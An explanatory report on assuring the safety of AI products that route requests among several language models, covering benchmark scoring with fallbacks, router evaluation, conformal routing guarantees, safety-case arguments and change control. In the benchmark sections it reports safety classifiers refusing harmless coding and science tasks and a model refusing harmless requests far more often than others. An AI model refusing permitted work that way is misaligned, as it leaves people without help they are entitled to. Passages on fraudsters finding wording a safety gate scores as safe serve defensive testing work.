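A test that names a specific fallback model may cover a different configuration from the one in the product. Inspect's examples name a model, such as Opus 4.8, but an operator can instead let Anthropic choose the fallback based on the subject of the refusal. Anthropic does not publish this default routing for each model, so testers learn which fallback was used from the responses.

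### Benchmark scores with a fallback

When Fable 5 came out, companies that publish benchmark scores had to decide how to count fallback answers from Opus. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes three approaches. Some evaluators counted these answers as part of Fable's score, some also published a score that counted them as failures, and some separated out the tasks that Fable had completed alone.

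Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how much the choice can matter. Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic tasks, ran Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. On its SRE Bench, 195 of the 262 tasks involved a fallback. The published percentages imply the task counts below and can also be used to calculate a third score.

| Way of counting | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
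| Fallback answers count | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| Tasks with a fallback count as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
| Only tasks without a fallback | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. An operator that uses the same fallbacks should expect a score of about 22.9%, and one with no fallback configured should expect about 10.7%. The 41.8% is Fable's score on only the tasks its classifiers let through. Those tasks may be easier or harder than the rest, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of what Fable would score with its classifiers off.

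Some kinds of task trigger the classifiers more than others. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that refusals on the company's biology benchmarks "were not random". Fable 5.1 refused all the long-horizon tasks and nearly all the tasks in the therapeutics and biosecurity sets.

A broad average can hide large effects on particular subjects. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th. An operator building a tool for chemists would have learned very little from the index. Vals AI's launch notes, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), did identify the benchmarks that the fallback mainly affected.

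The share of fallback answers depends on the test set and the unit of measurement. At the launch of Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, recorded fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, and in 2% of a set of real-world work tasks. Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens. The refund assistant's customers ask about neither graduate science nor office work, so the shop can't use any of these numbers as *w* and has to count fallbacks in its own requests.

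Scores can also change when the model stays the same. After Fable 5 returned from its suspension with a new cybersecurity classifier, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reported that the model's score on the software benchmark APEX-SWE had fallen by about 10 points, to 54.8%. The classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3% on its own. Results on professional-services tasks hardly changed. A benchmark score therefore needs a date and a description of the filters as well as a model name.

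Published scores mostly exclude the effects of outages. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* states that the company retries a failed request up to 30 times and does not publish results affected by persistent failures. This is a fair way to measure a model's ability, since an outage at the host doesn't reflect it. But customers whose gateway switches to a fallback after one timeout get the fallback's answer, which the score doesn't include.

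All these benchmarks measure ability. They show how to report results for a mixture of models, but not how often the mixture gives harmful answers.

### Judging a router against the best single model

Operators that route requests for safety reasons need to know whether the router does better than using one model for everything. Bhatti and Vaddina show that the answer depends on how the evaluator picks that one model. The comparison is unfair if the evaluator picks the model with the least harm in the test results, because an operator has to choose before seeing them.

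The same mistake is easy to make when choosing a fallback. Suppose the shop runs 150 tests on each of five candidates, and each candidate's true failure rate is 2%. A given candidate has a 5% chance of passing all 150, but there is a 22% chance that at least one of the five does. If the shop picks that one, its record of "no failures in 150 tests" is due to luck, so the shop needs to run fresh tests on it.

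To measure the effect on safety, Bhatti and Vaddina used public results for 44 models on 393 harmful behaviours from seven categories, such as copyright violations. They counted an answer as harmful if either of two judge models classified it as harmful.

1. Divide the categories into five groups and set one group aside for testing.
2. Train a router on the other four groups, and choose the best single model on the same four.
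3. On the group set aside, measure the harm from the router and from that single model.
4. Also find the single model that did best on the group set aside, which requires the test results.

They repeated this for each group and for pools of different sizes. The table shows the average share of harmful answers.

| Models in the pool | Best model, chosen on test data | Router | Best model, chosen on training data |
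|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

The router did worse than the model chosen with hindsight but better than the one chosen in advance. With all 44 models included, some model had a perfect record on every group, so no router could have done better than the hindsight choice.

The size of the bias depends on how the evaluator splits the data. When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so that every category appeared in both training and testing, choosing on test data lowered the comparison model's harm by 0.003 to 0.030, or 0.3 to 3 percentage points. When they held out whole categories for testing, the bias was 0.045 to 0.113. The table comes from a separate run, in which the smallest gap was 0.043. The held-out version is more relevant to safety because operators worry most about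 requests unlike those they prepared for.

The router's apparent gain over the honest choice came almost entirely from picking one good model. With two models in the pool, a rule that used the router's predictions only to choose one fixed model achieved 98.2% of the gain, and in larger pools all of it. The median difference between the router and the honest choice was zero. In a benchmark for agents, Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that even a perfect router could reduce harm by at most two percentage points if it had to choose before the agent started work.

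Routing did help when the data was divided at random, beating even the hindsight choice by 1.5 to 3.6 points. The router's AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a request that leads to harm than to one that does not, was 0.86 with random splits and 0.65 with new categories (0.5 is no better than guessing). The router had apparently learned which categories were dangerous for which models, which was of little use for categories missing from its training data.

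The exact figures depend heavily on the data and the judges. Of the seven safety datasets that Bhatti and Vaddina examined, the bias was large only in this one. Removing a single category, copyright, reduced the difference between held-out and random splits from 4.1 points to 1.1. With all 44 models, the bias was 11.3 points when either judge's verdict counted but only 1.2 points under one of the judges alone. The direction of the bias is certain, though, because a choice made using the test results can never look worse than one made without them.

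Choosing a model only because it causes the least harm can also lead to one that is too cautious. The least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A shop that chose its fallback this way might grant no forbidden refunds but turn away many customers who were owed a refund.

### A router with a guaranteed violation rate

In *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin and Bauer (2026) built a router that sends a request to the cheap model only if a gate, a small prediction program, gives the request a high enough safety score. They define a violation as a request that the cheap model gets wrong and the expensive model would have got right. The router has a statistical guarantee that limits the share of violations among the requests sent to the cheap model.

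The operator sets α, the highest acceptable violation rate, and δ, the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails.

1. Train the gate on requests for which the correctness of both models' answers is known.
2. Take a separate calibration set, also with known results, and score every request in it.
3. For each possible threshold *t*, count the requests *n* that score at least *t* and the violations *k* among them.
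4. Calculate an upper bound on the true violation rate from *k* and *n*.
5. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is at most α. If there is none, send everything to the expensive model.

The bound in step 4 is the Clopper-Pearson bound. It is the violation rate *p* at which *k* or fewer violations in *n* requests would occur with probability δ:

Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*) = δ, summing over *j* from 0 to *k*

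C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* requests out of *n*. With no violations and δ = 0.05, the equation becomes (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives the rule of three. The general form also handles a few failed tests. One failure in the shop's 3,000 tests would raise the 95% bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

In this invented example, α is 5% and δ is 10%.

| Threshold | Requests to the cheap model | Violations | Observed rate | Upper bound |
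|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.8 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.7 | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 5.9% |

The procedure picks 0.8. An engineer who looked only at the observed rate would pick 0.7, because 4.0% is below the limit, and would have no margin for sampling error in the calibration set.

Uddin and Bauer tested the gate on recorded answers from Mixtral-8x7B as the cheap model and a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the expensive one. On school mathematics problems, with the violation limit α set at 30%, the gate sent 36.7% of requests to Mixtral, and 28.0% of those were violations. Tuning the threshold on the observed violation rate sent 59.6% to Mixtral, but 31.7% of those were violations, which exceeded the limit. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, with α at 20%, both methods stayed within the limit. The gate sent 90.3% of the questions to Mixtral and reduced costs by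 87%.

These experiments concerned wrong answers by models that operators have long since replaced. Their tolerances were also hundreds of times looser than the shop's 0.1%. With a 0.1% tolerance and δ at 10%, the calibration set needs at least 2,302 requests above the threshold, with no violations among them. Uddin and Bauer's calibration sets contained about 1,100 mathematics problems and 2,100 MMLU questions, so neither was large enough to support a 0.1% tolerance.

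The shop would also have to change the definition of a violation, because a forbidden refund costs $40 even if the large model would have granted it too. Under the current definition, a request that both models get wrong counts as safe for the cheap model, since routing did not make the outcome worse.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that calibration requests and future requests come from the same mixture. Suppose gift-card refunds make up 5% of the small model's traffic, and the model gets 40% of them wrong, compared with 2% of everything else. The overall error rate is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 3.9%, within a 5% tolerance. After Christmas, gift-card refunds rise to 30% of the traffic and the error rate becomes 13.4%, although neither the models nor the gate have changed. Even before Christmas, customers with gift cards were getting far worse service than the guarantee suggests,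 because it applies to the overall error rate and not to each group's.

The procedure also assumes that the violation rate falls as the threshold rises. Because it tries many thresholds on the same data, one could otherwise pass by luck. Uddin and Bauer found that the assumption held for 99.3% of the steps between thresholds in mathematics and 99.8% in MMLU. They also mention a stricter search that starts at the highest threshold and works down, which doesn't need the assumption. They split the data only once for each experiment, which is not enough to check a guarantee that may fail one time in ten.

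The shop can look for these failures before it relies on a gate. It can leave out one type of request, such as gift cards, calibrate on the rest and measure the violation rate on the type it left out. It can also calculate the rate for each type separately, and recalibrate when either model changes. A calibration set of ordinary requests won't include wording that a fraudster has found the gate scores as safe, so the shop has to test such wording directly. The guarantee also doesn't cover requests below the threshold, which the gate scores as too risky for the small model. If a fallback takes these requests when the large model goes down, the shop needs forced tests of the fallback on them.

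## Arguments that cover a set of configurations

Clean tests on a fallback show how that fallback behaved. To claim anything about the whole product, the shop also needs an argument that extends the results from the tested configurations to every configuration a request can reach. The argument could take six forms.

| Form | Top claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
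| Separate cases | Each listed configuration meets the limit | A full set of tests for each one | A configuration missing from the list |
| Common minimum | Every model met the same minimum before it joined the pool | Admission tests with the product's own prompt, tools and filters | A model that changes after admission, or requests unlike the tests |
| Outside limits | No configuration can cause more than a stated loss | Tests of the server that enforces the limit | A way round the server, or a harm that the limit does not count |
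| Smaller reachable set | No request can reach a configuration outside the list | Routing settings, forced faults and logs of serving models | An unchecked fallback or a silent change by a supplier |
| Product family | Every permitted combination of options meets the limit | Shared evidence for the core, plus evidence for each option and for the rules that combine them | An undeclared difference, or an interaction between options |
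| Average bound | Failures across all traffic stay below the limit over a stated period | Upper limits on each configuration's share and failure rate | A shift in traffic, including one that an attacker causes |

Most products will need several of these arguments together. For example, making a separate case for each configuration depends on having a complete list of configurations, and only an argument about which configurations are reachable can support the claim that the list is complete.

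### A separate case for every configuration

Aircraft designers faced this problem with integrated modular avionics, in which shared processors can run many functions in many arrangements. In *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, Bate and Kelly (2003) judge that justifying every possible arrangement would be "unfeasibly expensive" unless there are only a few processors and functions. A case for one arrangement costs less, but each later arrangement needs a new case, which sacrifices the flexibility that made the design attractive.

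The refund assistant has only twelve configurations, few enough to make a separate case for each. Running 3,000 tests on each configuration takes 36,000 requests, which would cost $720 at two cents per request, plus the work of checking the results. But the number of configurations grows quickly once the shop also varies the precision of the weights or the point at which a model takes over a conversation.

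### Testing pairs instead of every combination

Pairwise testing is a standard way for software testers to shorten such a list. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes telephone software with four settings: the type of call, the billing method, the connection and the billing server. Each setting has three options, so there are 3^4 = 81 combinations. The tester picks a smaller set in which every pair of options from different settings appears at least once.

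Nine combinations are enough for four settings with three options each. The following set would suit a team that wants to vary the model, its precision, the point where it takes over and the state of the safety classifier.

| Test | Model | Precision | Takes over | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | 16-bit | At the start | On time |
| 2 | Large | 8-bit | Between turns | Down |
| 3 | Large | 4-bit | Mid-answer | Late |
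| 4 | Small | 16-bit | Between turns | Late |
| 5 | Small | 8-bit | Mid-answer | On time |
| 6 | Small | 4-bit | At the start | Down |
| 7 | Fallback | 16-bit | Mid-answer | Down |
| 8 | Fallback | 8-bit | At the start | Late |
| 9 | Fallback | 4-bit | Between turns | On time |

The set has one configuration for each of the nine pairs of model *a* and precision *b*, with each setting's options numbered 0, 1 and 2. In each configuration, the takeover point is the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 3, and the classifier's state is the remainder when *a* + 2*b* is divided by 3.

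Four settings with three options each form six pairs of settings, and each pair has nine combinations of options, so there are 54 combinations to cover. Each test covers six of them, and nine tests cover all 54 exactly once. Fewer than nine would not be enough, because the model and the precision alone have nine combinations and each test covers only one of those.

The method relies on the observation that most software failures involve few settings. In one NASA database application that Kuhn and colleagues cite, 67% of the failures were each triggered by a single value, and 93% by at most two. Even so, they warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, and consider it insufficient for mission-critical software. The nine tests above cover only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three options.

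A pass is much weaker evidence when outputs are random. Suppose that the small model pays a forbidden refund in 5% of the conversations that it takes over mid-answer. Only test 5 contains this pair, and a single run has a 95% chance of passing. The shop would need to run test 5 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. To show with 95% confidence that a combination fails less than 0.1% of the time, it would need about 3,000 clean runs of that combination, or about 27,000 for all nine. These runs would not bound the failure rate of the other 72 combinations.

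Failures in AI systems also may not follow the pattern of ordinary software. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, points out that combination testing aims for coverage and does not predict how interactions affect a model's behaviour. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured what such tests miss in models that answer questions about pictures. They damaged the picture in 20 ways and the wording of the question in 20 ways, then tried all 400 combinations on each of 1,500 questions.

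In one case, a slight blur and a few misread letters in the question each left the answer correct, but together they changed it from "Black" to "Brown". For two models from the Qwen family, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed all 40 single changes failed under at least one combination. Sets of 25 tests that covered every pair of settings found only 53% to 57% of these questions. Testing the most severe combinations first found 65% to 68%, and testing in an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%.

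Wan and Wang turned off random sampling, and about 90% of the failures recurred when they repeated the tests, so chance explains little of the gap. They varied the inputs, not the serving model, so their percentages do not apply to routing. Their results do show that neural networks can have many failures that pairwise tests miss.

Pairwise testing can still find, with few tests, faults that occur every time, such as a gateway that omits the system prompt from requests to one fallback. The shop could run the nine tests after each change to its settings, but should not count them as evidence of a failure rate.

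### A common minimum for the pool

An operator can set a minimum that every model must meet before it joins the pool. If each admitted model fails on at most a share *b* of the requests that it receives, the same limit applies to the product:

*F* = Σ *w*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ ≤ *b* × Σ *w*ᵢ = *b*

The shares *w*ᵢ drop out because they add up to one. An outage or an exhausted quota can then move all the traffic to one model without breaking the claim, provided that the model's limit also holds for the requests it now gets. Models should therefore be admitted for particular roles, so a small model that qualified on simple requests would have to qualify separately before taking over complicated ones.

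The minimum can also be set too high. Bate and Kelly advise engineers to state what they will accept from another part of the system, rather than what they would ideally like, because too strict a demand excludes usable parts. If the shop required every fallback to write as well as the large model, it might admit none. Its refund claim only requires forbidden refunds to stay below one in 1,000, which a model that writes less well may well achieve.

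Such a minimum covers only the failures that the admission test measures. In Kadadekar's experiments, a test of quality alone would have admitted quantized models that no longer refused many of the requests the original models had refused. The minimum also applies to only one version of a model, so a host that replaces the weights under the same name brings an untested model into the pool.

### Limits outside the model

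The shop can also restrict what any model can do. Machinery engineers prefer such measures. Adler and Klaes explain that the standard method for machinery first removes or limits a hazard in the design, then adds protective devices, and only then relies on warnings to the user. Limiting the force of a robot's gripper reduces the harm the robot can do, whatever commands its software sends, but also makes the robot less productive.

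Lee and colleagues call an argument from such restrictions a control argument. They call an argument a barrier argument if it relies on several independent safeguards, each of which could stop the harm. The safeguards' independence needs its own evidence. For example, the refund assistant's classifier and spending limit are not independent if one wrong gateway setting can disable both.

Suppose the shop's payment server refuses any refund above $200, any second refund for the same item, and any refund that would take the day's total above $5,000. The assistant's refunds then cannot cost the shop more than $5,000 in a day, even if a supplier replaces every model overnight. The shop can support this claim by testing one conventional program, which is much easier than testing twelve configurations with random outputs.

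But 125 forbidden refunds of $40 fit within the daily total. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference design for autonomous agents, similarly rates control over an agent's actions as strong protection for the boundary of what the agent can do, but not for "the absence of abuse inside that bound". This rating is based on expert judgement, not measurement, and assumes that the control stands between the agent and its actions.

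The assumption fails if the assistant can also issue vouchers through another, uncapped system. A spending cap does not prevent a false promise or a leaked home address, because neither passes through the payment server. The cap can also cause harm, since a fraudster who uses up the $5,000 by noon blocks every legitimate refund for the rest of the day.

### A smaller reachable set

Instead of testing a configuration, the shop can make it unreachable. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

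| Change | Configurations left | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | The assistant always tries to answer |
| Send the request to staff when the classifier is late | 6 | Some customers wait |
| Buy more quota instead of using the older model | 5 | The shop pays more |
| Remove the failure fallback | 4 | Customers wait during a full outage |
| Use only host A | 2 | Customers wait whenever host A is busy |

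The first change halves the list and is probably the best value. If the classifier is late for 0.2% of 10 million requests a year, staff would receive 20,000 extra requests, or about 55 a day. The last change saves less testing than it seems to, because the host it would remove serves the same weights and could be tested with the shop's existing requests.

To support the claim, testers cause each fault on purpose and check the log to see which model answered. The gateway also has to check every attempt, including fallbacks, against the allow-list. Pinning a conversation to one model removes most handovers.

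An allow-list can specify a model and a host, but the shop still depends on the supplier for notice of changes to the precision or the inference engine. The shop also needs to test the message or staff queue that replaces a removed configuration, particularly if customers rely on a quick answer.

### A product family with declared options

A product line is a family of products that share a core and differ in planned ways, such as aircraft engines that customers can order with different sensors. *A Safety Case Approach to Assuring Configurable Architectures of Safety-Critical Product Lines* (Habli and Kelly, 2010) shows how one safety case can cover the family. The paper uses Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram that breaks each claim into smaller claims until evidence can support them directly.

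Arguments that apply to every product form the core. Where products differ, the diagram shows a choice and a note, called an obligation, that names the design decision behind it. One example concerns thrust reversers, which must never deploy in flight. Every engine has three checks against this, two on valves and one on locks. Some aircraft makers also want an interlock on the throttle, so the argument includes it as an option. The engineers assume that the failure rate is at most one in a billion flight hours whether or not the customer chooses the interlock.

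Some configurations differ because one option replaces another. An engine controller needs the temperature and pressure of the incoming air, which it can get from smart sensors through a shared data connection or from passive sensors through a dedicated pipe. Habli and Kelly put an argument contract between the claim that the readings reach the controller safely and the argument that supports it. The supporting argument is that the data connection keeps its traffic separate if the sensors are smart, or that there is a spare pipe if they are passive. The rest of the safety case uses the claim and doesn't depend on which sensors are chosen.

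The refund assistant can use the same structure. Its core contains the returns policy, the payment server and the log, and its variation points are the model, the host and the permission to pay refunds. One contract could require that the serving model pays a forbidden refund on fewer than one request in 1,000. Tests can show that a model with permission to pay meets this contract, while a model without permission meets it because the payment server rejects any refund it attempts.

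The modules can be joined only if their claims match and their assumptions are consistent. Bate and Kelly require each module to list its evidence, the conditions under which its argument holds and the support it needs from other modules. If one module assumes a temperature of 10 to 20 °C and another assumes 20 to 30 °C, the combined argument is inconsistent even though each module is correct on its own. The refund assistant has the same problem if the tests of the large model assume a working classifier and the product keeps running without one.

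Bate and Kelly also have separate modules covering the rules for combining parts, the interactions between parts, and the changes from one arrangement to another. Some accidental interactions travel along an intended connection, as when a faulty processor floods a shared data line with messages. In a routed product, the conversation history is such a connection. It is meant to carry the customer's words to the next model, but it also carries the previous model's mistakes.

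Habli and Kelly limit their method to products in which engineers can trace, examine and justify the effect of each variation. They call the method "not suitable for novel and complex applications in poorly understood domains". Engineers can trace a change of sensor to a known set of readings, but a change of model could affect any decision the assistant makes. The structure therefore works well for permissions, classifiers and logs. For the choice of model, it shows where the argument needs evidence but cannot reduce the number of tests much.

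### A bound on the average

The shop may be content to limit forbidden refunds across all its traffic. This allows it to leave very rare configurations untested. Suppose that 6,000 clean tests on each common configuration bring the bound for the tested part of the traffic to 0.05%. If a share *u* of refund requests reaches untested configurations, and the shop assumes that these always fail, the claim holds when

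(1 − *u*) × 0.0005 + *u* ≤ 0.001

This gives a *u* of at most 0.05%, or 5,000 of 10 million refund requests. If the main service had 99.5% availability, ten times as many requests would go to its fallback. The average bound can therefore tolerate a fault that lasts a few hours a year, but not an ordinary failover.

If the shop makes the same claim for every hour, not only for the whole year, *u* can reach 100% during an outage, and the fallback then has to meet the limit by itself.

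### The refund assistant's argument written out

Suppose the shop now sends a request to staff whenever the classifier is late, which leaves six configurations. It also removes both fallbacks' permission to pay refunds, so they can only record a request for staff. It has run 3,000 clean tests on each of its two main models on host A, using the kinds of request the router sends them, but only 300 on each model on host B.

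The top claim is that, on every route, the assistant pays a refund that the policy forbids for fewer than one in 1,000 refund requests. The argument has six steps.

1. Only the six listed routes can answer, and the classifier checks every request. The evidence is a series of forced outages, spent quotas and classifier delays, with a log of the serving model each time.
2. The two fallbacks cannot pay refunds. Tests of the payment server show that it rejects their credentials.
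3. Both main models on host A meet the limit. Each has 3,000 clean tests.
4. Both main models on host B meet the limit. Each has 300 clean tests, which support a bound of only 1%. **Unassured.**
5. A model that takes over a conversation meets the same limit as in a new one. There is no evidence for this. **Unassured.**
6. No refund exceeds $200, and no item is refunded twice. Tests of the payment server support this for all six routes.

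| Route | Pays a forbidden refund in a new conversation | Pays one after a handover | Promises one without paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, host A | Below 0.1% | Unassured | Unassured |
| Large model, host B | Unassured | Unassured | Unassured |
| Small model, host A | Below 0.1% | Unassured | Unassured |
| Small model, host B | Unassured | Unassured | Unassured |
| Failure fallback | Cannot pay | Cannot pay | Unassured |
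| Quota fallback | Cannot pay | Cannot pay | Unassured |

The shop has not yet established its top claim. To close the gap in step 4, it could run 2,700 more clean tests of each model on host B, or withdraw permission to make payments there until it has. For 95% confidence in all four main routes at once, it would need about 4,400 clean tests on each route.

Handovers are a more awkward gap, because they can undo the protection in step 2. During an outage, the failure fallback might promise a refund that the policy forbids. The fallback cannot pay refunds, but when the large model returns and takes over the conversation, it may pay this one because the promise is already in the conversation. The shop could send every refund to staff once a conversation has changed models. If it also pins conversations, this should affect few customers.

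The top claim does not cover promises, but the shop may have to honour them. Its testers can search the 6,600 existing test conversations for forbidden promises without sending new requests. The fallbacks need new tests, because none of those conversations involved them.

Even with these repairs, the argument would not cover an unannounced change by a host, or a fraudster whose messages differ from the test requests. The payment server's tested limit would still cap each loss at $200.

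### Whether separately assured models need a further argument

One objection is that most of this is unnecessary if every model in the pool already has a sound safety case. Engineers do reuse approved parts. Habli and Kelly note that civil aviation allows a system to move to another type of aircraft without a new assessment if its maker can show that the design, installation, application and operation are similar. OpenAI made a related assumption when it accepted gpt-5-thinking's results as proxies for the pro setting.

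The difficult step in the argument is from the models to the product. In *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for modernising safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend that each step of an argument be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. They accept that this can require more evidence. The step from "every model is safe" to "the product is safe" is deductive only with further premises about traffic, safeguards and handovers.

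Routing and redirects determine which requests each model receives. Suppose six models each fail on a different 0.1% of the same set of requests. A router that sent each of these requests to the model that fails on it would produce a failure rate of 0.6%. An ordinary router is unlikely to do this by chance, but a fraudster who can influence the route will look for such matches. A safety redirect also sends its fallback a much higher proportion of dangerous requests than an average test set contains.

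A model's safety case may rely on a classifier or account monitoring that does not carry over when the gateway switches hosts. There are also assumptions that no component can guarantee. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. Clothing can hide that heat, and no other part of the machine can prevent this, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear. Similarly, if testers examined a model only in English, the shop has to test it in other languages or keep conversations in those languages away from it.

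A handover between models creates a state that neither model's tests included. Bate and Kelly treat safety as a property of the whole system, not a "sum of parts", so they add modules for interactions and changes of configuration.

For some products, testing each model separately is enough. Consider a tool that translates product descriptions one at a time. It uses two models, each tested with the tool's own prompt and filters on a random sample of descriptions. The gateway sends each description to whichever model is less busy, regardless of the text, and neither model sees the other's work. If both models have error rates below 1%, the tool does too. The operator still has to show that these conditions hold, but can do so in a page, without a new safety case.

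The conditions apply to claims about single requests. A limit on total losses requires adding up the losses from all the models, since two models that each lose just under $5,000 a day could together lose almost $10,000.

### Open-ended pools

Some operators may want a pool that models can join without the operator's approval, such as a gateway that always picks the cheapest service on the market. On one view, nobody can assure such a product, and Habli and Kelly come close to saying so when they exclude poorly understood domains from their method. Adler and Klaes describe a similar problem with robots in open surroundings, where engineers cannot foresee every object a robot may meet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that it is particularly hard to predict whether and how opaque models with open-ended uses will cause harm, although it considers rudimentary safety cases already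 feasible. Applying these warnings to model pools is an inference, but a fair one, because an unknown model combines all of these difficulties.

The opposing view is that limits enforced outside the model are enough, because they apply to any model. Control arguments in Lee and colleagues' taxonomy use this reasoning, as does Srivastava's example of a server that rejects large refunds whatever the model writes. Neither work claims that such limits make a whole product safe. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* rejects that idea, arguing that no single countermeasure is enough.

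*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes three settings for AI agents, each with its own risk factors: agents under one organisation's control, agents shared between organisations, and agents in open environments.

A dynamic safety case changes along with the product. Lee and colleagues describe a proposal by Cârlan and colleagues that links the case's claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators. In Lee and colleagues' own pattern for systems that keep changing, the claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after an update. This claim depends on a controlled update process, a comparison with the previous version, indicators within agreed limits and a record of who approved the change. An operator could treat each new model in the pool as an update.

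The pattern requires only that the new model show no statistically significant decline, and a worse model can easily pass when there are few tests. If the old model fails none of 300 tests and the new one fails three, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, although three in 300 is ten times the shop's limit. For comparisons with a human or another system, Lee and colleagues use a better rule, which requires evidence that the new system is worse by no more than a stated margin. The shop should apply that rule to new models too.

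Live indicators in a routed product also show a problem only after customers have met it, and they provide little data on a fallback that rarely runs. Dynamic methods can therefore keep a tested pool under review, but they do not replace admission tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* lists when and how developers should update a case after deployment among the questions that still need research.

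Which models an operator can allow into its pool depends on the claim it needs to support. Limits enforced outside the model can support a claim about maximum loss even for untested models, but a claim that refunds follow the shop's policy needs evidence about the model itself. The shop could let any model answer questions about opening hours and reserve refunds for models that have passed the admission test. The payment server would then have to check which model requested each refund, because the router will sometimes misclassify a customer's refund request as a simple question.

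## Change control, records and legal duties

The argument for the refund assistant covers six listed routes and holds only while that list is accurate. In a typical year, suppliers retire models, engineers retrain the router and classifiers get new versions. Change control is the procedure an operator uses to detect these changes, work out which evidence they affect and approve the new arrangement before it reaches customers.

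### Variation within the approved set and changes to the set

A safety case for a routed product approves pairs. Each pair joins a configuration *c* to a kind of request *r* that it may answer:

*A* = {(*c*, *r*) : the evidence shows that *c* meets the limit on requests of kind *r*}

The assistant can send a complicated request to the large model and the next, simple one to the small model without anyone's approval, because both pairs are in *A*. A change is an event that adds a pair to *A*, undermines the evidence for a pair already in it, or sends requests to a pair outside it.

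The definition needs pairs because retraining a router leaves every configuration as it was. Suppose the shop replays 10,000 logged refund requests. The old router sent 7,000 of them to the small model, and the new one sends the same 7,000 plus another 400. If the small model fails on 0.05% of the old requests and 2% of the new ones, its failure rate becomes

(7,000 × 0.0005 + 400 × 0.02) / 7,400 ≈ 0.16%

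This is above the shop's limit, although neither model has changed. The replay tells the shop which 400 requests to test.

| Event | What it changes | What the operator has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained router or new threshold | The requests each model receives | The requests that moved |
| New classifier version | The requests that the product blocks or redirects | Missed dangerous requests, and the fallback model on its new traffic |
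| New fallback target | One model in the pool | Admission tests, a forced switch and handovers |
| Retired model | The route that its requests take | The replacement, as a new model |
| Model name that now points to a newer version | The weights behind the name | The new version, as a new model |

The last event is the easiest to miss. Suppliers often offer a dated name for one version, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, and an alias without a date. The alias can move to a newer version. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after the dated version shut down, and which model it would then point to. OpenAI's list of November 2026 gives both names the same shutdown date, 11 December. If the alias had kept working, it would have moved the developer's traffic to an untested model without an error message.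 Using a dated name avoids this switch, although requests to OpenAI's dated names have also returned many different configuration identifiers.

### A planned retirement

Requests to a retired model fail, but most retirements come with notice. Fable 5 was an exception, and its users lost access in a day. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic told developers on 5 June 2026 that Claude Opus 4.1 would retire on 5 August, and recommended Opus 4.8. That was 61 days' notice, one day more than the minimum Anthropic promises for public models.

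Suppose the shop's large model was Opus 4.1. An engineer might replace it by changing only the model name in the settings file, which could break the assistant. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any request that sets the temperature to a non-default value, so a shop that had lowered it would get an error every time. Under the failover rules described earlier, Zuplo's gateway would not switch models after this error, while Alibaba Cloud's would send all the large model's traffic to the next service on its list. Deleting the temperature setting fixes the error, but the replacement's word choice will then differ from that of the model the shop tested.

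The date also depends on the host. Anthropic's dates apply to its own API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry, while Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own. DigitalOcean (2026), another host, dropped the model on the same day as Anthropic. An operator that uses a second host for failover has to look up both dates, or its hosts may end up serving different generations of the model.

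Providers can also retire the models they recommend as replacements. In June 2026, OpenAI told users in *Deprecations* to move from the image model gpt-image-1-mini to gpt-image-2 before 1 December. In November, it announced that gpt-image-2 would shut down on 10 February 2027. A customer who migrated on the last day would have had 71 days before the next move.

Suppliers' pages also do not reliably preserve their past recommendations. Anthropic's entry for 14 April 2026 now names Sonnet 5.5, which was not released until September, as the successor to Sonnet 4. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a customer notice from the automation service Make, named Sonnet 4.6 as the replacement. An operator that followed the original advice should save a copy of it, because an auditor who looks it up later may find a different model recommended.

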